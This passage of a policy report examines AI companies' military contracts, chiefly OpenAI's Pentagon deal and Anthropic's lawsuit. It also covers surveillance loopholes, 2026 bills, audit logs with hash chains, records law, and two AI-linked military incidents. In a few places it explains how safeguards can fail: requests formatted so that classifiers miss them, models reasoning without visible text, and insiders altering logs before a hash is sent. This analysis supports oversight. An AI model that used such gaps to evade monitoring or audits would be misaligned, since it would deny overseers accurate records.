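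The government mainly objected to a supplier having a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. The concern is reasonable, because a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company's approval. But Anthropic had no practical way to exercise a veto. The judge found it undisputed that the company could not enforce its limits technically, see the department's requests to Claude, or shut the model down once the department had it.

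Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused the supply chain statute. She stayed the ruling for seven days to let the government appeal, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different statute. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing authorized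 work.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude. Lin wrote that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes, so a company can keep its limits only if it is prepared to lose the contract.

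### The agreement with the Department of War

OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic had refused. Under the published contract text, the department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI still said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's, because it did not depend mainly on a usage policy.

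OpenAI relied partly on engineering to enforce its limits. The models run only in cloud data centers, not on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI also runs what it calls a safety stack, layers of software around a model that are meant to prevent misuse. The stack includes classifiers, programs that check requests or replies for signs of prohibited use. OpenAI said it kept full control over this software and would not supply a version of its models without safety training. Engineers with security clearances would work alongside government staff, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

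This gives OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had, at least on paper. It could also expose OpenAI to the argument that Katsas accepted. A supplier that can update its classifiers while the Pentagon is using a model is better able to block lawful military work than one that hands over a finished model and keeps no access to it. In a dispute, the Pentagon could make that argument against OpenAI with stronger technical evidence than it had against Anthropic.

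The published contract text is much narrower than OpenAI's three red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI announced a flat ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract prohibits the models from directing them independently only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It bars the models from making other high-stakes decisions only if existing rules already require a human to approve them. For intelligence work, the original text prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and required compliance with the Constitution, surveillance statutes and Executive Order 12333. Nearly all of these clauses restate duties the department already had.

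The March 2 amendment went further by prohibiting the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department accepted that this rules out deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI said the department had also "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the models without a new agreement.

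### What changed in July

The July principles apply to all of OpenAI's national security and law enforcement work, including the existing contract with the Department of War. In the accompanying post, OpenAI called the February restrictions "consistent with" the principles. The two sets of limits are compatible, but they differ in what they cover.

| Use | February and March wording | July principles | Change |
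|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | Red line against mass surveillance; contract bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with bought data | No "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring; no punishing people for exercising their rights; no fabricated evidence | Wider in the people and abuses covered, narrower on authorized monitoring |
| Use of force | Red line against directing autonomous weapons; contract bars this only where existing rules require human control | No attacks without appropriate human authorization and limits that people have set | Narrower than the red line, firmer than the contract |
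| Other high-stakes decisions | Red line against automated decisions; contract covers only those that already need human approval | No system may make or automatically trigger decisions about a person's rights, liberty, safety or legal status | About the same as the red line, with a clearer definition |
| Evading oversight | No red line | No use to get around audits, approvals or legal duties | New |
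| Deployment without oversight | No red line | OpenAI should not deploy powerful systems that nobody suitable can oversee | New |

OpenAI's largest retreat from a red line concerns weapons. In July it wrote that "appropriate human judgment" over force "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must instead make informed decisions about the conditions of use, such as the type of target, the area and the duration. Suppose a naval commander releases a group of drones to attack missile boats in a strait for six hours, and software picks each boat. Read literally, the February red line would prohibit an OpenAI model from directing those drones. The July principles could allow it, although OpenAI promised "heightened scrutiny" for systems that automate much of the targeting process.

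This account is close to the Pentagon's own. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that an analyst at the Congressional Research Service reads this as requiring a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate without manual control. The ban in the contract clause applies only where policy requires human control, so it may exclude very little if the policy requires only human judgment. The July principles are better in this respect because OpenAI set its own standard, which still applies if the Pentagon relaxes its policy.

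OpenAI's July principles on surveillance are stronger than the March amendment in some ways and weaker in others. The amendment protects Americans, while the principles cover everyone within a government's jurisdiction, including foreign visitors and the residents of other countries whose governments buy OpenAI's models. The principles also prohibit specific abuses, such as inferring people's sensitive traits in order to disadvantage them. But they don't mention bought data, and the phrase "unauthorized or unconstrained" seems to leave room for large-scale domestic monitoring that a government has authorized and placed under some rules. OpenAI defined domestic mass surveillance as mass surveillance "as defined above", but the text above it lists bad practices without specifying what makes surveillance "mass".

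The new rule on oversight could be the most demanding of all. OpenAI wrote that it should not deploy powerful AI where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee" its use. It wants government overseers with enough authority, expertise and access to be able to examine high-risk deployments. If an "appropriate actor" means an oversight body with working powers, OpenAI might have to refuse an agency whose inspector general the president had just dismissed, or a program that only a board without a quorum could review. If an agency's internal compliance office is enough, the rule would exclude almost no democratic customers. OpenAI has not said which reading it intends.

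OpenAI plans to clarify the principles by applying them, and compared the process to common law, in which each ruling becomes a precedent for later ones. But it promised only to share its precedents "with the company", whereas courts publish theirs.

### The critics' case

Critics of the Pentagon agreement argued that its limits might add nothing to existing law. They said that government lawyers can already interpret the law to allow much of what worries people, that officials can stretch the words meant to prohibit it, and that outsiders cannot read the rest of the contract. Most of these critics wrote within days of the deal. They relied on agencies' past conduct and did not cite any misuse of OpenAI's models.

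The clearest gap in the law concerns data that the government buys. Phone apps and advertising companies collect people's locations and browsing habits, and data brokers sell them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, quoted Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, who said the government may lawfully buy such information in bulk and have AI analyze it. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, the Defense Intelligence Agency had already bought Americans' location data and used it without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warned that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. Cost used to limit such surveillance, because a department that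 bought a million people's messages could not pay enough analysts to read them, but a language model could read them all.

OpenAI first answered this criticism badly. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security, told a critic online that the Pentagon "has no legal authority" to analyze commercial data at scale, although a declassified intelligence report from 2022 had described agencies collecting it. The amendment of March 2, published after Jain spoke, was a much better answer. It names purchased data, so the contract now appears to prohibit something that the law allows. Critics noted, though, that the main clause opens with "consistent with applicable laws", a condition that government lawyers routinely say their surveillance programs meet.

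The critics also distrust the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Intelligence agencies distinguish targeting a person from collecting that person's messages incidentally while targeting someone else. In 2013, a senator asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, and Clapper answered, "Not wittingly." Documents leaked a few months later showed that the NSA did so routinely. An agency could similarly run a model over a huge foreign dataset, obtain profiles of thousands of Americans, and claim that it had not intentionally surveilled any of them. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word was a "get out of jail free card".

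The meaning of "surveillance" is similarly unclear. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would consider it surveillance to use a language model to compile dossiers on citizens from existing databases. (Anthropic partly funds a political group that Carson co-founded.) OpenAI replied that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to conduct it. That reply does not settle whether compiling such dossiers counts as surveillance.

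Another objection is that the rules can change. OpenAI said its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen its limits. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who had consulted a national security lawyer, called this a highly unusual way to read a contract. The published text only partly supports OpenAI's reading. It cites the January 25, 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing weapons before use, but the sentence about human control refers to department policy without a date. The issue became more pressing on June 5, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days.

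Astral Codex Ten also questioned the value of cloud-only deployment, since a model in a data center could steer a weapon over a data link, as a pilot flies a drone from another continent. An OpenAI researcher replied in a personal post on Windows on Theory. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* argues that a large general-purpose model is a very poor fit for the task, and that militaries want autonomous drones mainly because they keep working when an enemy jams the link. This is a convincing reason to think the Pentagon would not choose OpenAI's models to fly drones, but it applies less to choosing targets, which does not need a fast or constant connection. The researcher accepted that the models might eventually help people select targets.

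Excerpts of the contract cannot settle these disputes. Mulligan wrote, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would clear up the confusion, and that any exclusion of the NSA should appear in it. Parts of a contract for classified systems may have to stay secret, but that is little reason to withhold a clause that OpenAI has already described in public. Members of the armed services committees could ask to see the whole contract, which is probably the quickest way for an overseer to learn what the limits are.

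### Verification without an oversight role

In February, OpenAI said its cloud deployment would let it "independently verify" that nobody had crossed its red lines. In July, it wrote that it "is not the right institution to oversee government use of AI" and that its visibility into highly sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited". In August, it disclaimed any oversight role over the government.

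These statements are compatible up to a point. Any supplier may check whether a customer is keeping to a contract without becoming a public authority. A cloud company that notices a customer sending spam can close the account without ruling on whether the customer broke the law. But OpenAI's contract defines several of its limits by reference to law. To decide whether a model has directed a weapon in a case where the rules require human control, for example, OpenAI would first have to decide what the rules require. Astral Codex Ten asked who decides when the company and the department disagree, which the published terms do not specify. According to The Intercept, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the agreement.

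OpenAI also faces a technical limit on what it can verify. The researcher at OpenAI argued that safeguards against mass surveillance need not be perfect, because surveillance on that scale would produce so many requests. This holds if the classifier's misses are more or less random. If an agency made 10,000 prohibited requests and the classifier caught only 1% of them, it would still raise about 100 flags. But if each request contained a list of phone numbers and travel times, with nothing to show that the owners were Americans, the classifier would miss all 10,000 for the same reason. To do better, OpenAI would have to know where the data came from and why the analyst wanted it, and that information is in the agency's files.

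Even a correct flag might not reach anyone with the power to act on it. OpenAI could end the contract, but nothing in the published terms obliges it to tell an inspector general or a congressional committee what it found, and secrecy rules might prevent it from telling anyone else. OpenAI, which has no mandate to investigate, may therefore have evidence of a violation that the overseers with that mandate lack. The August initiative does not solve this problem, because its pilots concern records that agencies hold, and OpenAI did not offer overseers the flags from its own classifiers. A simple remedy would be to require OpenAI to report serious flags to a cleared inspector general, but neither side is likely to welcome OpenAI informing on its customer.

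### The bills of 2026

OpenAI said in July that it supported legislation on some of the riskiest military uses of AI, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it did not name a bill, though several were available. In March, Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported that Senator Adam Schiff was drafting a bill in response to the Anthropic dispute. On March 17, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act. Her office said it would require human authorization for lethal strikes by autonomous weapons, prohibit the use of AI to spy on Americans and keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons with a person. In June, *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, on the bill tracker wtfvote.us, showed no progress beyond referral to the Armed Services Committee.

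Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a stricter bill on June 2. It would bar most fully autonomous weapons and the use of AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. Democrats wrote nearly all of these proposals, which had little chance of passing a Republican Congress as separate bills. Their sponsors therefore tried to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes.

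The Senate Armed Services Committee put many of the limits on weapons into its version, which it approved in June by 18 votes to 9 (Small Wars Journal, 2026). According to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. It keeps the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system and shut it down, and that the military keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. These rules would bind the department whichever company supplied the model, and an inspector general could review the records.

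The House version is looser and leaves most of the details to the Pentagon. It gives the department a year to update its own policy and requires procedures for identifying the commanders responsible for each use of force. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). The two chambers must agree on one text before anything becomes law.

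Congress already requires some disclosure, though these requirements do not prohibit any weapon. Earlier defense acts require the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and to report every year until the end of 2029 on its approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 also requires it to notify the committees within 30 days each time it waives the directive's review process.

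Domestic surveillance has received less attention than weapons in the defense bill. Liang noted that the Senate committee's text protects Americans less specifically than the rival Democratic bills would, which leaves the critics' main worry about the OpenAI contract largely unaddressed. Congress could also legislate through the renewal of Section 702, which has lapsed, though collection continues under a one-year court approval from March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported in November that two leading Democrats on intelligence, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were pushing for renewal before the new Congress takes office.

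The argument in Congress was about whether to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages and whether to attach the renewal of Section 702 to the defense bill, a question still undecided on November 18, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Neither question is specifically about monitoring AI. Outside Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) urged lawmakers to use the lapse to close the loopholes before AI outpaces the law, and Guariglia (2026), in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, objected to settling the matter in the defense bill.

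A warrant rule would affect AI indirectly. If an agent searched the database for an American's name, the rule would presumably apply just as it would to an analyst. But an agent might instead summarize every message to and from a foreign target and describe the Americans who appear in them, without searching for any of them by name. Patel (2026) argued in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that using language models erodes the existing safeguards for Americans. Whether a warrant rule would restore those safeguards depends largely on how Congress defines a search and whether the agency keeps a record of what the agent did.

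## The record of an AI-assisted decision

A rule about how agencies may use AI can be enforced only if a reviewer can later find out what the system did and what officials did with the result. OpenAI built its pilots around this idea, and one of its August principles was that government use of AI should be "traceable and legible". An agency's use of AI can be traceable without being legible, and neither is the same as knowing why a model gave its answer.

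### Traceability and legibility

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct a decision afterwards. It requires an audit log, a time-ordered record of what a system received, did and produced. How legible a log is depends partly on who reads it. An engineer at an audit office might follow a log that a judge could not, so an agency has to test whether its logs are legible to the people who will review them.

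Explainability is a different property, which concerns why a model produced a particular output. A log can show that a model received 12 documents and then generated the sentence "The cargo is probably ammunition", but researchers cannot yet reliably translate the billions of calculations in between into reasons. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem, because its reply is another output that may not match the calculations. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and a log can capture that text. But in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

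Reviewers often don't need an explanation of how a model processed its inputs. If a model relied on a satellite photograph from 2016 to describe a building in 2026, an inspector general can conclude that the photograph was too old.

Public transparency concerns who can see the record. Three cleared investigators might be able to trace and understand a decision that is kept secret from everyone else, and that would be enough to satisfy OpenAI's principle.

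The Pentagon also uses the word "traceable" in the AI principles it adopted in 2020. Its definition is mostly about whether staff understand how a system works and whether its methods and data sources can be audited. A department could meet that definition with good technical manuals and still be unable to reconstruct what happened on a particular day.

### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a naval intelligence analyst wants to know whether a cargo ship called the *Orchid Star* is carrying ingredients for rocket fuel. The analyst asks an AI agent. The agent searches a shipping database, opens nine documents, runs two through a translation program and returns a paragraph saying the ship is "possibly" carrying ammonium perchlorate, used in solid rocket fuel. The analyst shortens the paragraph and sends it to a commander. The commander approves a boarding, and the boarding party finds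 fertilizer.

A complete log of this decision would have eight kinds of entry.

| Entry | What the log should hold | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| User | The analyst's identity, role and access rights, and the time | Whether this person had authority to ask, and to use the data |
| Model version | The exact version and its settings | Whether the agency had approved it, and which other decisions relied on it |
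| Instructions | The analyst's full request, plus any standing instructions from the agency or supplier | Whether the question assumed its own answer |
| Sources retrieved | A copy of each document, with its date and origin | Whether the information was current, relevant and lawfully held |
| Tool calls | Every command the agent issued, with the result or error | What the agent looked for and what it missed |
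| Output | The complete answer, as the model generated it | Whether the sources supported the answer |
| Edits | The text before and after, and who changed it | Whether a person added or removed a doubt |
| Approval | The commander's identity, the time, and the material the commander had | What the person who made the decision knew |

With these entries, a reviewer could probably find the mistake in an afternoon. The tool calls show that the agent searched for the ship by name. Two ships have the same name, and six of the nine documents concern the other one. Ships carry a permanent identification number partly for this reason. The edits show that the analyst deleted "possibly". The approval entry shows that the commander received two sentences and no sources. The agent's search, the analyst's editing and the briefing format all contributed to the mistake, and each needs a different remedy.

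A log that left out the tool calls could easily mislead the same reviewer into thinking the answer was based on nine genuine documents. If the log left out the edits, the reviewer could also blame the model for certainty that the analyst added.

The log should hold copies of the documents and the answer, not only links to them, because someone may update or delete a database entry after the decision. The reviewer also cannot recreate the answer by asking the question again, since a language model's output is usually partly random and suppliers retire old versions.

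Even this small task could generate several hundred lines written for computers. A legible version would describe the events in order, in ordinary language, and link each sentence of the final report to its source. The reviewer would still need access to the raw entries, because whoever writes the summary can leave things out. OpenAI proposes using AI for the separate job of searching millions of such entries.

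Logging also creates two risks. A store of every question that intelligence analysts ask would be a very attractive target for foreign spies, and analysts who dislike being watched might switch to a tool that keeps no log. Tight access controls would help with the first problem, but the second is harder to solve because the most careless users may also be the most likely to avoid the logged tool.

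### Making later changes detectable

An agency that keeps its own log can alter it. A hash chain makes changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. If someone changes one comma in the text, the hash looks completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

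Call the log entries e_1, e_2 and so on, in order. For each new entry, the system calculates

h_i = H(h_(i-1) ‖ e_i)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The first calculation uses an agreed starting value, h_0. Each hash therefore depends on its own entry and, through the previous hash, on every entry before it.

Suppose the log for the *Orchid Star* has eight entries, in the order of the table, and an official later rewrites e_5 to hide the careless search. If the official does not change the hashes, anyone who recalculates h_5 will find that it differs from the saved value. A more careful official would recalculate h_5 through h_8 and save the new values. The log would then be consistent, and a reviewer who had only the log could not detect the change.

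But if an inspector general received the original h_8 on the day of the decision, the forged log's final hash would not match it. To make them match, the official would have to find two different inputs with the same hash somewhere along the chain, which nobody can do in practice. The protection comes from someone outside the agency holding the latest hash. Even for secret work, an agency could easily send this 64-character hash to a court or a committee each day. If the system also mixes a random value into each entry, so that outsiders cannot test guesses, the hash reveals practically nothing about the contents.

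The method has limits even against alteration. If the agency sends a hash only once a day, an insider can rewrite that day's entries before the hash goes out. A mismatch shows that something changed after the last matching hash, but it doesn't identify who changed it or restore the original text.

A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that the system never logged. If the system did not log the agent's search, it would chain the other seven entries and calculate a valid final hash, which the inspector general would file without suspicion. An entry that was false when the system recorded it would also go undetected.

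A supplier that charges by usage has to count requests, and its count can reveal some omissions from an agency's log. If the supplier billed for 10,412 requests in a week and the log contains 10,398, a reviewer can ask about the other 14. This check wouldn't catch an analyst who used a chatbot on a personal phone. OpenAI did not mention hash chains or independent counts in August, though it could presumably support both for its own models.

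### When prompts and outputs count as records

The Federal Records Act, the main US law on government records, requires agencies to keep "adequate and proper documentation" of their decisions and policies, but not a log as complete as this. Agencies may destroy federal records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. The act covers secret agencies too. It defines a federal record as information that an agency made or received in the course of public business and preserved, or should preserve, as evidence of the agency's activities or for its content.

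The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 21, 2026) explained how this definition applies to prompts, outputs and audit trails. Its basic rule is that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether the material becomes a record depends on what officials do with it, such as relying on it in a decision, circulating it to colleagues or putting it into an agency system.

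In the *Orchid Star* case, the paragraph sent to the commander would clearly be a record. The model's full answer would probably be one too if the analyst saved it in an agency system and used it for official work, and similar conditions would apply to the prompt. It is much less certain that the agent's searches would be records, because they might exist only in the platform's audit trail. According to the National Archives, an audit trail does not become a record merely because the agency retains it within the AI system, but it does if, for example, the agency captures it and uses it for an investigation. Some products also let individual users switch the trail off.

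The log may gain legal protection only once an investigation begins, but an overseer may need the log to find out that there is something to investigate. Until an investigation begins, an agency that regards the log as a non-record can delete it without an approved schedule.

An agency can destroy some material quickly even when it counts as a record. It may destroy a "transitory" record, one that it needs for less than 180 days, as soon as it has no more use for it. It may destroy an "intermediary" record, one that helped to create a later record, once the later record exists. A prompt and a first answer that led to a finished intelligence report seem to be intermediary records. The underlying schedule excludes material that an agency needs as evidence of a decision. This exclusion should protect the prompt when a commander acts on the report, but the agency itself judges whether the exclusion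 applies.

There is a reasonable case for the guidance. Rough notes that nobody circulates or relies on have never been federal records, and it would be strange to make officials keep every idle question to a chatbot but not those notes. The National Archives also wrote that agencies' policies must allow proper scrutiny by Congress, and that the guidance sets no policy on AI governance. The guidance does not stop agencies from keeping more.

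Critics object to the discretion it leaves. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argued in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies effectively insulate their decisions from oversight when they fail to record their AI interactions. Their point is strongest for intelligence and military work, where AI interactions are not comparable to rough notes because AI can search a classified database or draft the report that a commander reads.

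Other public bodies have chosen stricter or more selective rules. Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) classifies any generative AI interaction that relates to public business as a public record. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* recommends using risk to decide which prompts, inputs and sources to keep with an output. The U.S. Army (2025) told its system owners to capture and manage the records that AI generates, including users' prompts, and warned that AI makes it possible to get around record-keeping rules "on a large scale". Its guidance covers Army commands, the National Guard and the Reserve, so it may not apply to an analyst in a joint command.

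Australia's approach is probably the most practical of these for national security, as long as someone other than the user decides what counts as high risk. An agency could then keep full logs for targeting, surveillance of individuals and decisions to detain people, and keep much less for drafting routine emails. The Senate committee's version of the defense bill would go partway toward this by requiring the military to keep the data and logic behind target selection.

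### The Raskin–Garcia letter

The president's official records are covered by the Presidential Records Act of 1978, not the Federal Records Act. The 1978 law makes those records public property and sets rules for releasing them after the president leaves office. While in office, a president has a lot of freedom over how to manage them, and courts have been reluctant to intervene.

In late October, House Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia wrote to Trump that this law covers chatbots. They argued that the prompts he and his staff enter, and the replies they receive, are presidential records (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). Their letter cited press reports that Trump had "spent hours" in December 2025 talking to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, during an Oval Office meeting with Musk. Trump had reportedly asked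 it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro.

Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing by November 11 on the White House's rules for keeping AI inputs and outputs, its contracts with suppliers, its methods of detecting violations, and its controls on cybersecurity and data access. They also asked about past chatbot incidents that had raised concerns. As the senior minority members of the Judiciary and Oversight committees, they could request this information but could not subpoena it on their own.

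Their legal argument is convincing on subject matter, since a question about the capture of a foreign president concerns official duties on any ordinary reading. It is less clear who would have the transcript. If the conversation took place through Musk's own account, xAI might hold the only copy. Congress has dealt with a similar problem for private email by requiring officials to copy official messages to a government account within 20 days. But that law defines electronic messages as communication between individuals, which seems to exclude a conversation with a chatbot. Congress could close this gap with a short amendment.

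Wilkinson also noted that the National Archives' guidance leaves unclear when something made for personal convenience becomes a federal record. Raskin and Garcia sensibly started with retention rules, because otherwise a committee that asks for a chat a year later may learn that nobody had to keep it. They cited two military cases from earlier in the year to show why the matter was urgent.

### The misidentified ship

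Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the first case on September 18 in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

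The most useful public summary of CNN's account is Schuler's (2026) *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at Special Operations Command used intelligence about the ship's manifest, its official cargo list, to question a chatbot. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to help write up the result in the military's usual report format. Military aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and stopped the operation.

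CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) added that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment. The outline of the incident is therefore credible but officially unconfirmed, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

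The account does not explain how the mistake arose, even if every detail is right. The model might have invented the nuclear connection or misread an ambiguous item on the manifest. The analyst might have asked a leading question, or one of the intercepts might have been wrong. A complete log, including the instructions, sources and first output, would let a reviewer distinguish between these explanations. An agency might withdraw a model that invents facts, but it would do better to retrain an analyst who asks leading questions.

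The second use of AI made the error harder to notice. Schuler observed that the report's familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers would normally assume that a person had weighed the evidence behind such a report. If the report had identified the AI-generated judgment and cited the log entries behind it, a skeptical officer could have checked the sources before any aircraft took off, though that officer might still have been too busy to look. The people who stopped the operation did so by examining the underlying intelligence, so at least some of it was available.

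The records guidance fits this case poorly. The finished report was plainly a federal record because it circulated and people acted on it. The first conversation with the chatbot, where the error seems to have begun, could count as an intermediary record, which an agency might destroy once the report was finished. CNN also found that military organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. A review tool that reads only one supplier's logs would be of limited use there.

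### The school in Minab

The second, much graver case is a missile strike that destroyed part of an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In their letter, Raskin and Garcia put the number of children killed at 123, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

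There is strong evidence that the United States was responsible, although the government has been slow to say so. In early July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that at least one US missile had hit the school, and that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the Pentagon's findings. An official told CNN, in a story carried by the California television station KEYT, that investigators had submitted findings to Central Command in April. The official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported a public demand for the findings on July 13. The inquiry was still unpublished on October 23.

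Old data is the best-supported cause of the Minab school strike. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cited a person familiar with the preliminary findings, who said Central Command used target coordinates based on outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The military believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Officials may also have had a chance to catch the error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cited three anonymous CNN sources who said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officers ignored them for "expediency". No published finding confirms their account.

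The role of AI is in dispute. The military used Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It also proposed which unit should strike a target and with what weapons. O'Connor (2026) recounted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the US and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cited two sources who said the military was also using Claude in the attack, but the Pentagon had not said how. This reporting does not establish that Claude had anything to do with the school.

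In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human error. In September, after speaking to officials involved in the unreleased review, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. It also reported that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarized the same investigation but mentioned only AI as a cause in its headline. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, from September. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped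 with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines do. Maven could have recommended the school because an old database entry called it a naval base, and officers could have approved the strike without heeding the alerts. The software would then have worked as programmed, people would have been to blame, and AI would still have contributed. The remaining disagreement is about how much Maven's recommendation mattered. It may have moved the school up a list that officers no longer had time to check, or only repeated a target they would have struck anyway.

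A complete log could settle several factual questions. The source entries would show the date of the intelligence behind the coordinates, and the output would show whether Maven recommended the site, and how highly. If the platform logged its alerts, the log would also show who dismissed them and when. Military Times quoted the question that became central to lawmakers' inquiries: "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" The approval entry would at least identify who signed off and what material they had.

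But a log that began on February 28 would start too late. If the failures went back years, the crucial event may have been a missed database update long before anyone planned this war. Reviewers would also need the database entry's history, including who last checked it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cited Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Maven project, as saying there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, which a log from that day would not show.

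The speed of the campaign also does not show how carefully people checked each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but if 100 officers shared the work, each would have had more than two hours per target. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets well before the war. Time stamps in the log would show how long each person spent on each target.

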